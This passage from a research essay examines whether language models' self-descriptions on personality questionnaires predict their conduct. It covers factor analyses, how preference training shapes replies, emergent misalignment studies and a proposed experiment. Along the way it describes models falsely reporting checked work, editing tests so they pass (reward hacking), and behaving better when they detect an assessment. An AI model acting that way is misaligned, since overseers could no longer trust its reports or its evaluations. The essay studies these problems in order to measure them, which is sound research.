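- *Boldness* is being original, confident and opinionated.
- *Verbosity* is adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

Contreras calls responsiveness a broad "good assistant" factor. Its statements come from 11 of the questionnaire's 12 topics, just as Schmit and Ryan's ideal-employee factor drew on several of the Big Five. But it accounts for only 8.0% of the variation in the answers, hardly more than deference at 7.8%, and all five factors together account for only 31.2%. The models' scores on responsiveness ranged from 1.49 for Gemma 3 27B to 3.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than clustering near the top.

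Desirable qualities also did not rise together. Responsiveness and boldness had a correlation of −0.35, and guardedness was nearly unrelated to everything else, with all its correlations between −0.09 and 0.09. If an ideal-assistant factor covered the whole questionnaire, caution, helpfulness and candour, or at least those that developers want, would rise together. However, Contreras worded the statements to make unflattering behaviour easier to admit, which may have made such a factor harder to find.

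Whether guardedness is independent also depends on the calculation. It is independent for the factors in the statistical model, but when Contreras instead averaged each language model's answers to the statements for each factor, guardedness correlated at −0.64 with deference. Models whose answers were more cautious about requests tended to describe themselves as less deferential. With 25 models, one or two unusual ones can change such figures considerably.

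The number of factors is uncertain too. A standard statistical rule gave 19, many of them small, and Contreras chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine. Even the more flexible version of the five-factor model had a comparative fit index of only 0.646. The factors were almost the same when Contreras analysed the first fifteen and last fifteen runs separately. But both halves contain the same 25 models, so the match shows that those models answer consistently, and a different set of models could yield other factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed substantially.

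### Do the answers match what models do?

Contreras then compared the models' self-reports with their behaviour. Each model answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, which gave 2,500 replies. The requests invited the relevant behaviour without demanding it. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model could answer with firm opinions or a neutral list. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the five factors, and three judge models rated all 2,500. No judge rated models from its own developer. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

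| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored about two standard deviations below average on guardedness in its own answers, but people rated it slightly above average. The self-reports and ratings should have agreed far more closely, because they concerned the same five qualities. Some correlations between people's test scores and their job performance may not look much stronger, but job performance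 is different from the traits a test measures.

Unreliable ratings explain some of the gap. If human ratings of a model have a reliability of *r*, even a perfect self-report can correlate with them at no more than √*r*. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31, so the maximum was about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that, so self-reported verbosity may match conduct fairly well. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62 and the maximum about 0.79, yet the observed correlation was slightly negative.

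The estimates for single factors are very imprecise. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the one apparent exception could be due to chance. The interval for boldness, from −0.33 to 0.47, is compatible with a moderate correlation. The average is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and models from the same developer are too similar to count as fully independent. The deference result is also weak because every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98. All of them rejected a deferential description of themselves, and answers that differ so little can hardly predict differences in behavior.

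Word counts provide a check on the models' self-reports that doesn't depend on raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated with reply length at only 0.12, compared with 0.44 for human ratings of verbosity and 0.87 for the judges' ratings. People apparently notice unrequested additions more than length itself.

On responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with the model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). The difference is only just significant (*p* = 0.04) and comes from a single test. If it holds up, developers who checked a model's self-report against another model's judgement could conclude that the questionnaire worked, even though people would see little connection between the self-report and the model's replies.

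The gap could also come from the format, since rating a statement is an unusual task that models may handle differently from a conversation. In Contreras's data, one half of the questionnaire used statements to rate and the other used situations with four possible replies. Although both halves covered the same topics, their scores had an average correlation of −0.07. A model's answers to one kind of question therefore did not predict its answers to the other, let alone its conduct.

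Han and colleagues had earlier compared the self-reports of 12 assistant models with their performance in tasks adapted from psychology. To test sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with an opposing opinion from the user and recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured how a model took risks in a card game, how it associated social groups with good or bad words, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

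About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. The larger models did somewhat better, with GPT-4o matching the human direction in 68% of cases and Qwen3 235B in 82%, but only Qwen3's result was clearly above chance. The tasks may explain some of the mismatch. An agreeable person may defer to a friend's opinion to keep harmony, but it isn't obvious that a model that scores as agreeable should defer to a stranger's view of a moral dilemma.

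Han and colleagues' second experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds. When they told the models to adopt an agreeable persona, self-reported agreeableness rose so much that it strongly predicted whether the persona was in the prompt (a coefficient of 3.95), whereas sycophancy did not (0.03). An instruction to be self-controlled similarly raised self-reported self-regulation but hardly affected risk-taking.

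*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched its tasks more closely to the questionnaire. It tested 25 models on four traits, using situations written directly from the questionnaire's statements, and people checked that each statement was relevant to its situation. The models' self-reports still predicted their behaviour poorly and often ranked the models in the wrong order. This failure can't easily be explained by the questionnaire and the tasks measuring different things, so it supports Contreras's result.

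### Are the tests valid for models?

Some researchers nevertheless consider personality tests valid for models. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) conclude that earlier work supports treating the tests as valid and reliable, though they name three groups of authors who disagree. The main evidence for validity is a study of 18 models by Serapio-García and colleagues (2025). According to Contreras's summary, trait scores from the largest assistant models correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human measures, and giving a model a persona changed the text it wrote in the expected way.

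That evidence is strongest for models assigned a persona. A model given a description of an anxious person can answer a questionnaire and write a message in keeping with that description. Okada and colleagues could largely recover the target traits of their personas, which supports the same conclusion. That conclusion may not extend to decisions, since Han and colleagues' personas changed the models' self-reports without changing how often the models gave in to a user. The evidence also has little bearing on a model with no persona, the case most like an applicant answering for herself.

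Critics mainly argue that reliability, which defenders also cite, is not enough. Contreras's scales were consistent, with correlations of at least 0.965 between the first and last fifteen runs, but they failed to predict conduct. A directional bias also makes answers consistent when few items are reversed. Answers that are consistent under one fixed prompt may still change on other occasions. *ActTraitBench* cites work by Bodroža and colleagues (2024) in which leading models often gave different answers when retested.

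*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) objects that personality questionnaires lack the predictive record for language models that they have for people. People's Big Five scores predict outcomes as serious as divorce and death, so psychologists have grounds for trusting them without knowing exactly how each answer came about. The paper's argument relies partly on Han and colleagues' results, however, so it isn't separate evidence that models' self-reports fail.

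The best opposing evidence comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which suggests that researchers have used the wrong questionnaires. When models answered fine-grained questions in the same session as the task, their self-reports matched their behaviour about as well as people's intentions match their actions. Big Five questionnaires did roughly ten times worse under the same conditions. When the questions and the task came in separate sessions, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but barely changed for honesty, which was measured by how well confidence matched accuracy.

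In the same session, a model's answers are still in the text and it can act consistently with them, much as an applicant who has just called herself punctual may make a point of arriving early for the interview. To be useful for predicting how a model will behave with users, the answers must also hold in later conversations that don't include the questionnaire. On this evidence, a detailed questionnaire might help somewhat in judging whether a model is overconfident, but not whether it will give way to a user who disagrees.

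## Could training for approval make a model coherent in what it says but not in what it does?

Han and colleagues found that assistant models describe themselves more favourably than their base models do, but in Contreras's comparison of 25 models, self-descriptions barely predicted conduct. Training might explain both findings. Much of it rewards replies that people approve of, and a reply can win approval by claiming good conduct as well as by showing it.

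### How preference training works

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call the training that produces a base model pre-training, and the further training that turns it into an assistant post-training. According to Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, post-training has at least two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from requests paired with good replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies to the same request, one of which an evaluator preferred. A common form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works like this:

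1. The model writes two replies to a request.
2. An evaluator, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one.
3. From many such choices, developers train a separate reward model to give the preferred replies higher scores.
4. They adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

Another form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs.

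The usual reward model turns a difference in scores into the chance that an evaluator prefers one reply to another:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the first reply scores 1 point more than the second, evaluators should prefer it 73% of the time. When the last step works perfectly, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user asks a model whether it checked its work. At first it answers "I checked every figure" 20% of the time and "I checked some of them" 80% of the time, and the first answer scores 1 point more. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the model now claims to have checked everything 65% of the time.

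This calculation doesn't depend on how many figures the model checked. Evaluators could give the false claim a lower score if they could see the model's work, but if they see only the claim, training makes it more common whether or not it is true. The formula also applies to each request separately, so for requests unlike any in the training data, the outcome depends on how the model generalises.

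### From approval to an ideal assistant

Combined with the research on applicants, this suggests the following argument:

1. Evaluators prefer replies that suggest desirable traits, such as care, warmth and calm.
2. Because these traits all look good, training strengthens the signs of them together.
3. Training acts directly only on what evaluators can see.
4. A model may therefore learn to present one consistently good character without behaving like that character out of sight.

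Several researchers have proposed parts of this argument. Contreras suggests that post-training may lead models to describe themselves coherently as a "helpful assistant" without making their behaviour match. Okada and colleagues find it unsurprising that models give favourable answers to questionnaires, since developers train them to be helpful and inoffensive. They compare sycophancy to impression management aimed at one user, and these answers to impression management aimed at society in general. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) connects applicant faking with the concern that advanced models may adapt their behaviour to perceived incentives.

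The earlier model of score inflation can make the argument more precise. Let *g* be how strongly training has pushed a model towards favourable self-descriptions, and let ρ be the fraction of that push that carries over to its conduct. For trait j, the self-description s and the conduct y are

sⱼ = uⱼ + g

yⱼ = vⱼ + ρg

where u and v are what they would have been without the push. Suppose that all the u's, the v's and *g* are unrelated across models and have a variance of 1. The table shows the resulting correlations.

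| ρ | Two traits in self-descriptions | Two traits in conduct | Self-description and conduct on the same trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In all three rows, models that claim to be careful also tend to claim to be calm, so we can tell only from their conduct whether training has changed more than their claims. The argument above is, in effect, that ρ is near 0 for conduct that evaluators don't see.

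The model also shows that a factor is different from a coherent character. If every developer pushed equally hard, the correlation in the first column would be 0, as with applicants who all inflate equally, even though every assistant would present itself as careful, warm and calm. A strong factor across assistants, in turn, wouldn't establish that any one of them is consistent from one conversation to the next. To study one assistant's coherence, researchers have to compare its answers with one another.

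### Models before and after training

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, made such comparisons and also measured something closer to conduct. They gave open models standard questionnaires about personality and values, and a second test that used 104 real requests, each with five ready-made replies. People had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking, so the researchers could link each reply to the traits and values of the people it appealed to. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability it gave to the replies associated with that value.

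In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, questionnaire scores for prosocial traits and values rose after tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores based on the models' likely replies to users rose in seven and fell in five. An evaluator who relied on the questionnaires would have concluded that the models had become more prosocial, but the replies provided little evidence of this.

Tuning did change the replies, however. The pattern of rises and falls across the ten values was similar in all four pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns). But the pattern in a model's replies was unrelated to the pattern in its questionnaire answers, with a similarity of −0.10. This is evidence that training changes conduct, but it is still consistent with a model acting differently from how it describes itself.

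Song and colleagues also measured how consistently a single model answers, by calculating the share of the variation in its answers that depends on which value an item measures. The share is 1 if a model gives 5 to both items about loyalty and 2 to both items about power, and 0 if it gives one item in each pair a 5 and the other a 2. On a 40-item values questionnaire, tuning raised the average share from 0.42 to 0.61, so the tuned models described themselves more consistently.

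The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, an item about being loyal to friends became a description of someone who gets in the car when an old friend calls at midnight. On the rewritten items, the share was 0.45 both before and after tuning, so the extra consistency seems to depend on recognising which value an item is about. Tuning had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in all four pairs, but four pairs are too few to provide strong evidence (*p* = 0.0625, the chance that four coins all land heads). The researchers found no such consistent pattern on a Big Five questionnaire.

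This is the closest existing test of the argument, and it supports part of it. But it measures the probability a model gives to replies somebody else wrote, rather than the model's own actions. The comparison also treats all post-training as one step, so it can't show what preference training contributed.

Han and colleagues likewise treated post-training as one step, and report that answers to Big Five items varied 40% less after it. But the assistants did not differ significantly from the base models on conscientiousness or extraversion. If training for approval pushed up every desirable trait, conscientiousness should have risen clearly, since it is one of the traits that applicants usually raise most. The researchers gave their behavioural tasks only to the assistants, so we don't know whether the gap between self-description and conduct existed before training or grew because of it.

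Some evidence suggests that training organises conduct too. *MTI* (2026) describes a system that scores models only on their behaviour, using about 193 runs per model. The base model's behaviour varied without much structure, while the instruction-tuned models' scores formed organised patterns. If this holds generally, coherence extends beyond self-descriptions. However, the paper's findings about RLHF depend heavily on a single pair of Llama 3.1 models, so it presents one of those findings as a hypothesis.

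Models may describe other people favourably as well as themselves. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model guessed users' Big Five traits from their stated preferences. It recognised every high trait but at most 40% of the low ones, apparently because a low score sounds like a criticism. The paper attributes this to RLHF, but its reported comparison does not include a model trained without RLHF. If models do flatter other people, their favourable self-descriptions may reflect a general habit of describing people kindly rather than an attempt to impress an evaluator.

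### Is preference training responsible?

Researchers need models whose developers have published a copy after each stage of training to tell the effects of the stages apart. Yang and colleagues used three such models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, to find out when sycophancy appears. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it shared the user's opinion, and how often its advice protected the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives averages over the three models, calculated from the published percentages.

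| Measure of sycophancy | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Shares the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the change happened before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. On the first measure, models gave in to objections less often after post-training than before.

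The size of the jump at SFT is uncertain. Base models can't hold a normal conversation, so the researchers gave them a plain question-and-answer prompt and, for the advice measure, scored only the coherent replies. Some of the difference may come from this change of format. On the opinion measure, SmolLM3 had already reached 92% after SFT, which left preference training little room to raise it. But neither point suggests that preference training creates sycophancy from nothing.

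Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They identified a pattern of activity inside each model that goes with sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. In two of the three model families, SFT data and preference data scored about equally on average, but there was far more SFT data. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. They note that this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the data caused the behaviour.

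OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through a later training stage that rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Sycophancy rose in five of the six before-and-after comparisons. The largest rise was in how often OLMo 3 shared the user's opinion, from 82% to 94%. This reward doesn't depend on an evaluator liking the answer, so approval can't be the only cause of agreeable behaviour.

The argument therefore needs a broader idea of approval. Developers choose the SFT examples, presumably picking replies they think a good assistant would give. A model trained to imitate those replies can learn the same favourable manner without anyone comparing two replies. The evidence covers only sycophancy, though, and other desirable traits may develop differently.

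### Conduct that evaluators can see

Models behave sycophantically in conversation, so training for approval clearly can affect conduct. Evaluators also judge whether code works and whether a model refuses a dangerous request. The important distinction may therefore be between observed and unobserved conduct rather than between words and deeds.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program and run its tests. An evaluator reads the final code and the assistant's report that all the tests passed. The assistant may have repaired the fault, or it may have edited a test to make it impossible to fail. If the evaluator never looks at the tests, both approaches earn the same score. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking because it earns the reward without doing what the reward was for.

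Work by MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers (2025) suggests that this distinction matters. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that they found broad misbehaviour in a model under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training then made the model behave safely in response to chat-like prompts, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions, often with software tools.

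This result is especially relevant because it covers actions as well as conversation, but it doesn't prove that the model behaved worse because nobody was watching. Agentic tasks differ from chat in length, format and available actions, and the training may not have generalised to them.

Unobserved conduct can't fully explain the mismatch either. Contreras compared self-descriptions with replies to ordinary chat requests, which evaluators do see during training, and the two still didn't match. Evaluators may have rewarded a cautious reply to one request and a bold reply to another without checking whether either fitted the model's self-description.

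### Where models differ from applicants

An applicant adapts her answers to the occasion. When Anglim and colleagues later tested job applicants for research purposes, most of the extra score they had gained as applicants had disappeared. Training, by contrast, changes the numerical settings that produce all of a model's answers, so the model doesn't revert to its earlier answers when the assessment ends.

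A trained model can still respond differently in different situations if it has learned to recognise them. Song and colleagues gave seven models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F₁, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false matches. The average scores were between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four standard questionnaires, but only 0.09 for realistic requests and replies. The models could therefore usually recognise what a questionnaire item measured, but hardly ever what a realistic exchange revealed.

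Popa and colleagues tested whether the apparent purpose of an assessment changes the answers. They gave seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, a test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy built from everyday situations. In one condition, they promised the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In another, they said the answers would help decide whether the model was suitable for a job at a psychological treatment centre, but did not tell it to make a good impression.

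Most models gave less manipulative and less self-important answers when a job was apparently at stake. The changes for psychopathy were smaller and less consistent. A prompt about a court-ordered evaluation generally had less effect than the job prompt. The job prompt resembles a real application more closely than an instruction to fake does, because the models had to infer which answers would look good. However, they may have inferred this from the type of job. The job was at a treatment centre, which has obvious reasons to avoid manipulative staff, and a prompt about selling cars might have produced a different shift.

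These results concern questionnaires, as does Salecha and colleagues' earlier finding that models recognise personality surveys. A disguised test of conduct is harder to recognise because the prompt need not mention an assessment. A model could present itself well on every questionnaire and still treat a realistic test task as ordinary work, in which case its behaviour in that task would be a fair sample of its usual conduct.

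Faking also presupposes an honest answer that the respondent would otherwise have given. A base model may not have one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes the persona selection model, a theory that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many kinds of character and post-training selects and refines one of them. On this theory, an assistant that describes itself more favourably than its base model did hasn't exaggerated, because the base model wasn't describing any particular character.

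A promise of privacy doesn't guarantee an honest baseline either. It removes a reason for a person to exaggerate, but for a model it is more text in the prompt, which may suggest a character who confesses to faults. Comparing a model's self-descriptions with its conduct avoids the need for an honest baseline. If a model claims to check every figure but checks only half of them, the claim is wrong whatever the model would have said before training.

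### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The most serious objection to the argument comes from the persona selection model. If training selects a character, rewarding careful replies should make the model act like a careful character everywhere, including where no evaluator looks, so ρ would be close to 1.

Research on emergent misalignment shows that the effects of training can spread in this way. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers, contrary to what its developers wanted, on subjects unrelated to programming. Training on something the model did had changed what it said. The persona selection model explains this as an inference that someone who slips faults into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways. Weckauff and colleagues cite two further results that fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues found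 features in a model's internal activity that represent a "misaligned persona" and help produce the effect. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful data develop similar internal representations of misaligned behaviour.

But the spread doesn't always reach the model's self-description. Weckauff and colleagues trained six copies of the assistant Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful data. They asked each copy 350 questions on sensitive subjects, ten times each, and another model rated the answers for harm. Separately, they showed each copy descriptions of a clearly aligned and a clearly misaligned AI system, 150 times, and asked which it resembled more.

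| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Three copies gave harmful answers and described themselves accordingly. The other three gave harmful answers and always chose the aligned description.

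For the copy trained on insecure code, choosing the aligned description may have been reasonable. If every question had the same chance of a harmful answer, a 65% chance of at least one in ten attempts would mean about a 10% chance in a single attempt. A system that answers harmlessly nine times out of ten may well resemble the aligned description more. But the copies trained on security and legal advice gave harmful answers about as often as those that called themselves misaligned, so the frequency of harm can't explain the difference in how they described themselves.

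The researchers also showed each copy one of its own answers beside an artificial alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The copy trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Choosing whichever answer looked better, as an applicant might, would produce this pattern.

In these experiments, the original assistant already described itself as aligned. Further training changed its answers but left most of that description in place. On a broader self-assessment, however, the same three copies rated themselves somewhat more misaligned than the original did (0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04). These results suggest that self-description and conduct can change separately. A preliminary analysis by Weckauff and colleagues offers weak support for this. It found that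 the directions in the models' internal activity that tracked harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, but so are almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The study also measured harmful answers, including advice, rather than actions.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) did measure actions, after training the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned version of it. The new model was misaligned slightly more often than the one that wrote the descriptions. The increase appeared in agentic tasks, while the new model still made misaligned statements less often.

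If training on self-descriptions alone can change what a model does, training on favourable ones might also improve its conduct. But text written by one model can pass on its tendencies to another even when the content seems unrelated, an effect called subliminal learning. The descriptions may therefore have passed on the misbehaviour regardless of their meaning. Self-descriptions from the ordinary GPT-4.1 did not have a similar effect, so training on self-descriptions was not in itself the cause, but this doesn't show whether their meaning mattered.

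The meaning a model attaches to a behaviour seems to affect how that behaviour generalises. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated the spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour by training the model on documents that broke the conceptual link between the two. A model that has learned to treat reward hacking as harmless apparently doesn't link it to having a bad character. By the same reasoning, training for approval would improve unobserved conduct only if the model links pleasing an evaluator with being good. If the model links it with being a skilled performer instead, the same training could strengthen only the performance.

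*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than selecting a particular character. It proposes repeating the training while forcing the model to answer questionnaires for various personas as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful while the personas stayed distinct, a change of character would be the better explanation. If the change is mostly damage, emergent misalignment is weaker evidence about whether the effects of good training spread.

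The evidence therefore shows that narrow training can affect distant behaviour, so ρ is not always 0. It also shows that self-description and conduct do not always move together. How far the effects of training for approval spread probably depends on what the evaluators reward and what the model has learned to associate with it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would train many copies of one base model and measure each after every stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has a useful design for this. It applies SFT, DPO and another form of reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B in different orders, and varies the mix of training data at each stage. It normally keeps the earlier stages balanced, so that a model generally enters the last one without a strong preference for either group being compared.

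Researchers could assign the copies to three kinds of preference training. In the first group, evaluators would see only what a copy says about its work. In the second, they would also see a full record of what it did. In the third, a control group, they would pick replies at random. The amount of preference data would vary from copy to copy within the first two groups, so the researchers could study correlations as well as averages.

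The training would reward signs of care and consideration but not signs of calm. If desirability links the traits, copies of the model that receive more of this training should also describe themselves as calmer. If training affects each trait separately, their self-reported calm should stay the same.

The tests would measure self-report and conduct on the same traits. To test care, a copy might have to check twenty invoices for errors. The software would record how many it opened, and the tester would then ask how many it had checked. The tasks must be ones where more of the trait is clearly better, as with care in checking invoices. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* gives an example where more isn't always better. A model that says it recommends putting the other person's perspective first may sensibly advise against it when that person's view is harmful.

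Each copy would do the tasks in two settings. In the apparent test, the prompt would announce an assessment. In ordinary use, a user would make the same request without mentioning an assessment and ask in passing how carefully the copy works. The table shows how scores should change after training in which evaluators see only self-descriptions.

| Hypothesis | Self-report in a test | Self-report in ordinary use | Conduct in a test | Conduct in ordinary use |
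|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training improves presentation everywhere | Better | Better | Same | Same |
| The model presents itself well when assessed, as applicants do | Better | Same | Same | Same |
| The model also behaves well when it detects a test | Better | Better | Better | Same |
| Training changes the model's character | Better | Better | Better | Better |

The group whose evaluators saw the full record would test whether training changes only the conduct that evaluators observe. If it does, these copies should open more invoices than copies whose evaluators saw only self-descriptions. They should then get a new task in which part of the work leaves no trace in the record that evaluators used. If the hypothesis is right, the copies will improve only on the recorded part.

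Suppose a copy opens 12 of the 20 invoices in both settings before preference training, and afterwards opens 19 in the apparent test but still 12 in ordinary use. The count has risen by 7 in the apparent test and by 0 in ordinary use. The difference between these changes, 7, measures how much training has made good conduct depend on the appearance of a test. If the copy opened 19 in both settings after training, the difference would be 0, and training would have improved its conduct in both.

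Checking when the changes appear would test the role of preference training. If Yang and colleagues' findings extend beyond sycophancy, most of the improvement in self-reports will already be present after SFT. If evaluators' choices cause the improvement, it will appear after preference training, grow with the amount of preference data and be absent from the control group. Rewriting the self-report items to hide their purpose would also show whether any gain depends on the model recognising the trait being measured, as it seemed to on Song and colleagues' values questionnaire.

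Results from copies of one base model might not hold for other model families, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with those too. They would also need to ask separate copies whether each prompt looks like a test. If the ordinary requests look like tests too, good conduct in both settings could mean either that the model's character has changed or that it behaved well because both settings looked like tests.
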